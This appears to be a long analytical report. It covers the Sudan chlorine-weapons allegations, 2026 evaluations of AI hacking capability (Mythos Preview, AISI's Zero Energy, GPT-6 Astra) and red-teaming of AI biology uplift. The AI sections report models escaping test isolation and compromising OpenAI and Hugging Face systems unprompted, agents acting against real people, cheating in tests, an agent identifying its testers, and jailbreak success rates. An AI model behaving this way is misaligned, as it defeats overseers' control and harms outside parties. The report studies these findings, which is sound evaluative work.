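Sudan denied the accusation on 23 May 2025 and announced a national committee six days later. In its letter to the Security Council about the committee, Sudan (2025) already called the claims "unfounded". On 4 June Mauritania formally requested clarification through the OPCW. Mauritania's *مذكرة شفهية* (2025), a diplomatic note, asked how the committee could stay impartial when Sudan's foreign ministry had said it did not believe the allegations. It also asked whether independent investigators would take part and whether Sudan had any chemical weapons.

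That July, according to the Sudan Tribune, Sudan told the Council that the committee would investigate once it received the necessary technical information, which the Americans had said they were willing to provide. Sudan says the information never came. This is a fair complaint, because an accusation without a date or place is hard to refute. But the committee did not need American help to examine the air force's flight logs or the army's purchases of chlorine.

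Sudan's health ministry reported in September 2025 that tests begun that April, about seven months after the alleged refinery attack, had found no chemical contamination. According to *Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays* (2026), a report by Sudan's state news agency, SUNA, the ministry also found normal radiation levels, which have no bearing on whether chlorine was used. In an interim report circulated at the OPCW in July 2026, the national committee said it had identified no evidence of chemical weapons use "in the locations examined". If a letter obtained by The New York Times is genuine, the committee's advisers included Brigadier General Tariq Hussain, the alleged head of the chlorine programme.

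Sudanese officials have also contradicted each other about whether American experts visited. The Sudan Tribune's *Sudan denies rejecting U.S. truce proposal at UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Sudan's UN ambassador told the Council on 26 June 2026 that a US technical team had collected soil from four areas. The United States told the OPCW in July that it had sent no investigators, and on 23 July Sudan's foreign ministry complained that Washington had never responded to its invitations to send experts. The ambassador was therefore probably wrong. If the samples exist, either government could show this by publishing the custody records and results.

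The ministry said in its 23 July statement that Sudan had never meant the committee to replace the OPCW and was ready to cooperate with the organisation under the treaty. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* notes that Sudan had previously rejected the work of a UN human rights fact-finding mission. The article adds that the ministry did not say which sites the American experts could have visited or how they would have worked. The offer is hard to test without those details, but the OPCW or another government could have replied with a list of sites.

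Sudan has also reminded the Security Council of the 1998 strike on Al-Shifa and the false claims about Iraq. In SUNA's *Sudan Again Rejects U.S. Claims That Army Used Chemical Weapons* (2026), a Sudanese diplomat adds that the United States compensated the factory's owner, although American courts rejected the owner's claim for compensation. The earlier errors are a good reason to ask for the evidence, but they don't establish what the army did in 2024.

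### The intelligence dossier

The New York Times investigation, published in September 2026, relied on a dossier from a Middle Eastern intelligence agency that the newspaper agreed not to identify. The dossier contains nearly 150 documents, images, videos and voice notes, and several thousand text messages. Much of it appears to come from the mobile phones of senior Sudanese officers.

In the messages, Hussain proposes in July 2024 that the army use chlorine against RSF fighters it could not drive out of Khartoum. He circulates sketches of a bomb combining an explosive warhead with about 15 kilograms of chlorine, and writes that the explosion will destroy any chemical trace. He reports that a cargo plane dropped a test bomb in the desert on 22 July. By October he claims to have made nearly 300 bombs. In May 2025, days after the US announced sanctions, Burhan tells him to "remove all traces"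 of the programme, and Hussain replies that this was done a month earlier.

Some of these details can be checked against each other. Hussain wrote in August 2024 that 20 imported cylinders would provide enough chlorine for 1,100 bombs. At 15 kilograms of chlorine each, the bombs would need 16.5 tonnes, or 825 kilograms from each cylinder. Large industrial chlorine drums hold roughly 900 to 1,000 kilograms, so his estimate is realistic. But a forger who knew about chlorine supplies could have worked out the same figures.

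Hussain also said he took cylinders from al-Manara, a water treatment plant in Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum. A public information video from 2016 shows yellow drums there that resemble those in the dossier's pictures of the bomb factory. The Red Cross told The New York Times that it gave the plant 30 cylinders in 2023, and the aid group CARE said it gave 35 between 2024 and 2025. Aid groups supply chlorine to prevent cholera, so its presence at the plant has an innocent explanation. But an auditor could compare the deliveries with the plant's water treatment records to look for missing cylinders.

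Experts who saw images from the dossier told the newspaper that these appeared to show a plausible chemical weapons effort, but that only impartial investigators in Sudan could confirm it. Former OPCW officials reached similar views about videos, documents and photographs that The Washington Post had obtained. In The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026), Gareth Williams describes what appears to be a rudimentary facility for filling cylinders. Lennie Phillips, a former OPCW investigator, thought the material was consistent with a weapons programme but was not enough to establish that anyone had used the weapons. The US determination concerned use, though production alone would also break the treaty, as Williams noted. It is legal to buy and own chlorine but not to fill a bomb with it.

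These investigations may provide less independent confirmation than they seem to. Two foreign officials and a former US official said that American officials used some of the dossier's images in January 2025 to assess whether Sudan had chemical weapons, so the dossier is not separate support for the US finding. The Washington Post described similar kinds of material. If that material came from the same agency, the two newspapers were examining one body of evidence, much as several American agencies had relied on the same source, Curveball.

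The source's motives also matter because several governments in the region have taken sides in the war. The National, which has covered the allegations extensively, is based in Abu Dhabi. Sudan accuses the United Arab Emirates of arming the RSF, and the Emirates deny it. None of this shows the messages are false, but it is a strong reason to have neutral specialists examine the original files.

### The refinery attack

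The best-supported allegation concerns the al-Jaili oil refinery north of Khartoum, which the RSF then held. On 13 September 2024 the RSF accused the army of firing "toxic" missiles at the refinery, and photographs on social media showed men at the plant wearing oxygen masks. That month Hussain wrote to a colleague that enemy fighters there "drank the gas". The RSF had an obvious motive to accuse its enemy, but it did so four months before the first American sanctions.

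In November 2025 the French broadcaster France 24 reported strong evidence that the army had used chlorine. It concluded that the weapons at the refinery were large gas cylinders, whereas the dossier describes smaller, purpose-built bombs. Either the army used both, France 24 misidentified the weapons, Hussain took credit for an attack that his unit had not carried out, or his messages are unreliable. The mismatch is slight evidence against a forgery designed to match France 24's findings, but it means the two investigations do not fully support each other.

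A group of former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi, where many Sudanese refugees live. The witnesses included emergency responders, people who had treated victims and people who said they had been exposed, according to The National's *Former watchdog officials further reveal Sudan Armed Forces' use of chemical weapons* (2026). Two witnesses described the refinery attack, recalling barrel-shaped objects overhead, strange smells, breathing trouble and changes to nearby plants. The National's headline makes a stronger claim than the one on the first report of the inquiry, Euronews' *Investigation finds evidence of possible chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026).

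*Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used* (Harding, 2026) reports that the former officials thought there was a "very strong" circumstantial case for this attack. But they could not identify the substance without access to the site. Identification is especially difficult at a refinery because burning oil gives off sulphur dioxide, which also irritates the lungs and damages plants, and many refineries keep chlorine to treat their cooling water. Conventional bombs could therefore have caused some of what the witnesses described. Medical records from that week, or a cylinder found in a crater, would help rule this out.

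The evidence for other attacks is weaker. Hussain reported that a strike on a munitions factory on 17 October 2024 had caused heavy casualties, but The New York Times found no mention of it in RSF statements or social media posts from the time. The RSF had strong reason to publicise such an attack, so Hussain may have exaggerated or invented it to please his superiors. The newspaper found no confirmed deaths at the refinery, but this is only weak evidence against chlorine use there, because 15 kilograms makes only about five cubic metres of pure gas, which wind can dilute to a survivable level within minutes.

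### The deadlock at the OPCW

In March 2026 Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, told the Council that he had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for further action on Sudan. His staff could not act without one. The governments that could have made such a request either lacked the evidence or did not hand it over, while Sudan complained that nobody had shown it any.

Sudanese civilians had already tried to get an investigation. A delegation from Sumud, a civilian political coalition, met the Council's chair, Thomas Schieb, in The Hague. The delegates brought reports of injuries and said that some victims were receiving treatment abroad. Lebanon24's *مطالبات دولية للتحقيق في استخدام غاز الكلور بالحروب الميدانية* reports that Schieb told them a majority of the Council would have to approve sending a team. Even with good evidence, a political coalition cannot make a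 formal request under the treaty.

Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference of member states in November 2026 that it was "disappointing" nobody had shared detailed information with her staff, according to allAfrica (2026). The New York Times had published its findings more than two months earlier, but the inspectors had still not received detailed evidence that journalists had seen. SUNA presented her remark as showing that the accusations lacked supporting evidence, but she was describing only what governments had given the OPCW, which may be less than they have.

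The United States and Britain also wanted different things from Sudan. In November 2025 the United States recognised the efforts of Sudan's national committee, but by July 2026 it was dismissing "domestic bureaucratic mechanisms" as no substitute for independent verification. Britain called in November 2025 for a credible national investigation, with its findings shared in full with the OPCW. Dallafior offered technical assistance for that investigation. Outside help could improve the chemical analysis, but Sudan would still choose the sites and witnesses.

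On 24 November 2026 the conference elected African members to the Council for the term beginning in May 2027, and Sudan lost its seat. Matiashe (2026), in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan*, reports that Tanzania and Tunisia replaced Sudan and Rwanda. The vote was not a finding on the allegations, but they probably hurt Sudan's chances, given the American campaign against its membership. Rotation among African states may also have played a part, since Rwanda lost its seat too.

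### What late samples could show

Inspectors who went to the refinery now would be looking for a gas released more than two years ago. Heat and wind would have dispersed most of it the same day. Chlorine that reached damp ground would have ended up mainly as chloride, which is also in table salt. If all 15 kilograms from one bomb settled evenly over a hectare and stayed in the top centimetre of soil, they would add about 100 parts per million of chloride, an amount that dry soils often contain naturally. Testing the soil for chloride would therefore provide almost no evidence for or against the attack.

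The alleged bomb factory is a better place to look for evidence. Hussain complained that leaking gas had killed insects and scorpions in a hangar overnight. Repeated leaks indoors could have corroded metal or formed chlorinated compounds in wood and plastic. As at Douma, inspectors would need comparison samples from similar buildings, and they would have to consider whether the reported clean-up had removed the evidence. Cylinders and valves might be more useful than residues, since their serial numbers could link them to an importer or an aid shipment.

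Records could last longer than any trace of the gas. The OPCW published its finding on the 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita more than nine years later, once Syria's new government gave it access to Syrian territory and original documents. In Sudan, flight records from Merowe airport, where the test flight reportedly began and most of the bombs were stored, could confirm or contradict Hussain's messages.

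### What each party could do now

The United States could give the OPCW its evidence in confidence, starting with dates, coordinates and the original image files. With the original files, specialists could check when and where each photograph was taken, compare the voices with known recordings and look for signs of editing. If the material came from a foreign agency, the United States would probably need that agency's permission to share it. The agency's government could also approach the OPCW directly. Secrecy made more sense before September 2026, when the Sudanese officers had less reason to suspect that someone had copied their messages.

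Sudan could invite the OPCW to visit Merowe, the refinery, the water plant and the alleged factory, and let inspectors question Hussain in private. It could also request a technical assistance visit, as Ukraine has done. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) describes how inspectors checked the chain of custody of samples that Ukrainian investigators had collected, and two laboratories independently identified the riot-control agent CS in them. Those visits identified the chemical but not who had used it. Ukraine was also the alleged victim, whereas Sudan is the accused party and could choose uncontaminated sites to sample. OPCW staff would therefore have to choose the sampling locations and collect the material themselves.

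Any member of the treaty, including the United States, could demand a challenge inspection without first winning the majority that Schieb described. The inspectors would still need safe routes through a country at war, and the accuser would have to disclose some of its evidence. If the inspectors found nothing, Sudan could present that as proof of its innocence. To reduce that risk, the request could cover cylinders, flight records and staff at named sites, so the result would not depend on finding traces of chlorine in soil.

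## Claims that AI models can break into computer systems, 2026

In 2026, AI developers announced that their own products were dangerous. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026), the American company that develops the Claude models, said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had abilities that "could reshape cybersecurity". It launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to companies that make or protect important software so they could search that software for flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release to the public and limited access to roughly 50 organisations.

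A developer has mixed motives for claiming that its own model can break into computer systems. It loses sales by holding the model back, which makes the claim more believable. But a reputation for building dangerously capable models also attracts customers and investors. The developer also holds almost all the evidence, because nobody else can test an unreleased model without its permission.

### What Anthropic published and withheld

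Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both finding vulnerabilities (flaws that let someone misuse a program) and writing exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers in every major operating system and web browser, without human help.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a 244-page model card, the first Anthropic had issued for a model it was not selling. Anthropic also published examples that outside programmers could look up, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. In a test on flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 usable attacks.

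The developer withheld the model and the details of most of the flaws. It had good reason to keep the details secret, since anyone who reads about an unrepaired flaw can attack the people still using the software. This secrecy can end sooner than the secrecy that protects an intelligence agent. Once the software's maker has issued a repair and users have had time to install it, the developer can publish the finding and let others check it.

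In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering for adoption. Anthropic also released a proof and supporting files. The Hacker News (2026) could not at first find anyone who had independently reproduced the result, but HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July. Their withdrawal is strong evidence that the finding was right, because they had the most to lose by conceding. The finding does not show that the model could break into a company's network, which is a different skill.

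Some government bodies also received Mythos Preview. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in April that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had it, while CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, did not. In Britain it went to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models and publishes many of its results.

### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

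AISI first gave the model short, isolated problems in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level problems. No model could solve any problems at that level before April 2025.

A real attack requires many steps in sequence, so AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers,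 so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access to them. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, chance alone would give a particular one six or more about 18% of the time. The improvement on The Last Ones is therefore weak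 evidence by itself, but the results on Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished, make it more convincing.

### Epoch AI's review of the public evidence

By May some users thought the alarm had been excessive. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes one unnamed person as saying that Mythos Preview found more than earlier models, even with weaker instructions. Anthony Grieco, chief security officer of Cisco, which had early access, valued the model's speed and its help in reducing false alarms. Both described a useful improvement, but less than Anthropic had claimed.

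The research group Epoch AI then collected all the public evidence it could find but did not test the model itself, so its work is closer to expert review than to independent sampling. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of test problems, most of which measure exploit writing, into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

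The review also explained why some well-informed people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview had two versions. Some published scores came from the early one, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the companies in Project Glasswing had received the stronger one. Several older tests had also become so easy that they no longer showed differences between the best models.

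Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. The index is not fully independent of the developers, because many of its scores come from their own reports, and Anthropic built and ran one of the four tests that contributed most to the model's lead. But the four also include AISI's networks, and the other two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, use real flaws in widely used software.

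The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws was weaker. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect a more powerful tool, but Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and an older model might also have found many more flaws with that much funding. Nobody has published a comparison of an old and a new model searching the same programs on the same budget.

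The companies' reports are mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

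Epoch AI's best counterexample is curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools he had already used. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but curl had been checked so often that it may have had few flaws left for even a much better tool to find.

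Anthropic's claim therefore held up better for exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This could still matter a great deal, because people have to check each report before anyone repairs the software.

### How a hash can commit a developer to a secret

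A developer that cannot yet publish a finding can use a hash function to prove later that it had the finding on a certain date. A hash function is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which produces 512-bit codes, usually written as 128 characters. Changing a single comma in the text produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its code, or to find two texts with the same code.

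The developer writes a description of the flaw, calculates its hash and publishes only the hash. Once the software's maker has fixed the flaw, the developer publishes the description. Anyone can then calculate the description's hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, the developer had that exact text when it published the hash.

The description must be hard to guess. Suppose it named only one of 680 programs, one of 20 types of flaw and one of four levels of severity. A laptop could hash all 54,400 possible texts in a moment and find the match. The developer can prevent this by writing a long technical description, or by adding a string of random characters and revealing it at the end.

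Anthropic (2026) publishes such hashes in a ledger on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. At first, each entry contains only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, and names the program and the type of flaw when the agreed period of secrecy ends. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. This is useful because a developer could otherwise publish hashes of thousands of guesses and quietly delete the wrong ones.

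The dates in the ledger are less useful because outsiders have only Anthropic's word for them. Anthropic states that "date committed" comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. A copy of the ledger that a library or newspaper saved on a known day is firmer evidence, since every hash in the copy must have existed by then.

A matching hash also cannot show that a flaw is real, or that an AI model found it. To confirm that flaws are real, Anthropic relies on six outside security firms that it hired. By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate may not apply to the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without the firms' review, and knew of fixes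 for 629.

The repairs are the best evidence in the ledger, since maintainers have no reason to repair a flaw that does not exist. The number of repairs is low partly because they take time. The figures are good evidence that Claude models find many real flaws. They are little help in judging how much Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors, because Anthropic counts all its models' findings together.

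### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no route deliberately left open by its designers. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

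On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had solved a cybersecurity simulation. They had to gain control of a research department's systems, and AISI gave them that goal without hints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, attributes the loss of a twelfth to an unrelated technical fault. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

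The attacks were cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra's at 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several conditions favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work.
- The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for an intruder or responding to one.
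- One of the built-in security features of Windows was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in setting up a router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords.

The router mistake matters most for interpreting the result. The models began from what AISI called "a position of assumed compromise", as if an earlier attacker had already got them inside. The test is therefore good evidence of what they can do inside a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one. AISI plans to run the next version from starting points both inside and outside the network.

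The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, served as a rough control, because it should have succeeded at least occasionally if the mistake had made the network easy. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier networks.

The success rate is more certain than it was for Mythos Preview. A model that solved Zero Energy only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably above 78%. But all 12 runs targeted the same network, so they don't show how often the model would break into other companies' networks.

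Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Zero Energy is small and, unlike most companies, has no cloud services. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that it may be more secure than many real networks, so the result could also understate what the models can do.

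### What the result implies for OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI sorts its models by how much harm they could do, and "Critical" is its highest level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a broad goal.

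In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities" and that OpenAI was delaying its release. That was a stronger claim than OpenAI's, which did not say that Astra had reached this level. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and that AISI considered its own results to support the rating.

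AISI's results fit the second definition fairly well. The models had only a broad goal and devised their own methods against a hardened target, but they started inside the network, so they did not carry out the attack from beginning to end. The first definition concerns many real systems, so a test on one simulated network can't show whether a model meets it. The results therefore provide partial support, and they are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own rating because AISI chose the test.

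An outside company, Irregular, had been more cautious in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that the observed capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The model solved all of Irregular's problems in simulated network attacks (GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%) and in finding and exploiting flaws (GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85%). It scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as the older model's 51%. Irregular and AISI may have meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different amounts of time. The evasion score is a reason to take seriously the lack of human defenders in Zero Energy.

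There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published by OpenAI in October 2026, describes how models with reduced safeguards got past the controls that should have isolated them during internal hacking tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. The account is more believable because it embarrasses OpenAI and because Hugging Face could have used its own records to contradict a false one. The incident shows that models less capable than Astra could already break into a real company's systems in some circumstances.

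AISI's results do not show how dangerous the public versions are. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into forbidden hacking work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI watches for suspicious accounts, but a high refusal rate is only partly reassuring when people can keep trying.

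Criminals do not have to use OpenAI's service. Haigh expected models with comparable skills to be available for anyone to download during 2027. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Those were reports of attackers using AI rather than tests of what it can do, and they don't establish which models the attackers had or how much the models contributed.

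### What evaluators need

Zero Energy reached a clear answer partly because OpenAI let AISI test the models without their safeguards. An evaluator with only the public versions would have seen mostly refusals and could not have determined whether the models were able to do the tasks they refused. Evaluators also need to know exactly which version they are testing, as the confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview showed.

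Evaluators also need to know how others ran their tests. For its own simulated networks, OpenAI reports whether a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, while Epoch AI's figures for AISI's networks are averages over single attempts. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would score 20% by Epoch AI's method but have a 97% chance of passing by OpenAI's. Anyone who didn't know this would mistake the difference in scoring for a large difference in ability. Evaluators should also ask the developer whether it trained the model on the test problems or similar ones, since only the developer can answer that.

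Evaluators also need enough time and computing power. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took longer than 42.6 hours, so a test that stopped after one day would have missed most of them. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). A failure under a tight limit is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

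Human testers need time as well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. If they had stopped at their first conclusion, they would have overstated the product's safety.

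OpenAI gives both institutes this access under voluntary agreements, which is the arrangement's main weakness. Testers who depend on a developer's consent have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and outsiders cannot easily find out what the testers asked for and did not get. OpenAI now calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and to support independent assessments. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage the risks. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

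*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how thorough such checks are. They range from a time-limited audit at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4, which should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. A level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, not how dangerous the model is. The scale would help readers see that "independently tested" can mean very different things. AISI's network tests were careful, but they would rank near the bottom because they covered one ability over a limited period with the developer's cooperation. AAL-4 would require access that developers do not currently give and methods for detecting deception that are still immature.

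The United States government has not published its framework for testing AI models, and people disagree about whether it should. It has good reason to keep the individual test problems secret, because developers could train their models on them and attackers might learn something from some of them. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the framework, such as which abilities the government tests, what result it treats as dangerous, how many attempts a model gets and who makes the final decision. If officials announce that a model has passed, people who do not know these rules cannot tell what the announcement means.

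### Who checks the evaluators

Most of what outsiders know about AISI's mistakes comes from AISI. In July 2026, it reported on its blog that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking tests. Cheating can produce a false positive, for instance when a model finds the answer in the testing software without breaking into anything. Evaluators therefore have to read what a model did as well as check its answer.

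AISI also disclosed a more serious failure, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine hacking test. In October it described changes to the security of its tests and examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack. AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection, which reduced the risk of a repeat.

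In April AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated test environment, and the agent identified AISI and a member of staff despite precautions. A model that can identify its testers might behave differently than it would for a customer, and if it deliberately performed poorly, it would look safer than it is.

AISI deserves credit for publishing these reports, which make its other findings more believable. But it was reviewing its own work, and it decided what to examine and disclose. AI evaluators do not yet face regular tests like those the OPCW's laboratories must pass. An organiser could send several evaluators the same models under code names, including an older one with well-known abilities, and compare their reports. A second team could repeat the Zero Energy runs for a few thousand dollars, but it would learn more by testing the models on a different network it had built.

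## Claims that AI models help novices do dangerous biology, 2025 and 2026

Because nobody can ethically ask a volunteer to make a biological weapon, evidence about whether AI models help with dangerous biology comes from substitutes, such as exam questions, the opinions of experts who have tried a model, written planning exercises, and laboratory work with harmless materials. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI relied mostly on exams, experts and written exercises when they announced that their models might help people obtain biological weapons. The results of a large laboratory trial did not appear until February 2026.

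### What the companies claimed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of answers about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires such safeguards for any model that could "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it "could not rule out" the need for the safeguards because Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, but it did not say that the model could provide such assistance. It added that it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below that level of capability.

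OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, rating its biological and chemical capability as "High". By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. But the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" of this. OpenAI's earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and the company thought that small improvements could add up to crossing it.

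Fortune (2025) told readers that the rating meant the model could provide meaningful assistance to novices, which presented a precaution as a finding. A company that says "We cannot rule it out" is describing the limits of its evidence, and the statement can be true even if the model would be no help at all.

The precaution was still reasonable. A false alarm leaves some legitimate biologists' questions unanswered, which does little harm compared with helping someone start an epidemic. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. But a claim of this kind is hard to refute, as the search for Iraq's weapons showed, so a developer should state in advance what test result would change its mind.

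### Question tests

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

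Novices who took the test with help from AI models scored only 28%. They may have used weaker models than the ones that scored 55% or more, but the gap suggests that an untrained person can fail to get a good answer from a model that can give one. The companies' thresholds concern what a person could do with a model's help, which a test of the model's knowledge does not directly measure.

Results also depend heavily on the questions. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, and it scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. Yet AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that every leading model AISI tested was better than human experts at troubleshooting, and that the best scored almost 90% higher.

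Some comparisons between models are weaker than they look. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that o3 usually got wrong and gave them to ChatGPT Agent, which answered four correctly. o3 had averaged 1.5. A different model that was only as capable as o3 would probably also do better than o3 on them, because it would have different weak spots. Internet access also complicates comparisons, since a model may find the answer to a test question online.

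### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it is. OpenAI gave seven biosafety and biosecurity experts three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT Agent that did not refuse such requests. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also thought that beginners would still need practical skills and judgment, and that some of the model's mistakes could waste months of a partly trained person's work. Experts from the company Signature Science found that the model gave no significant help in designing new threats beyond what existing resources offered.

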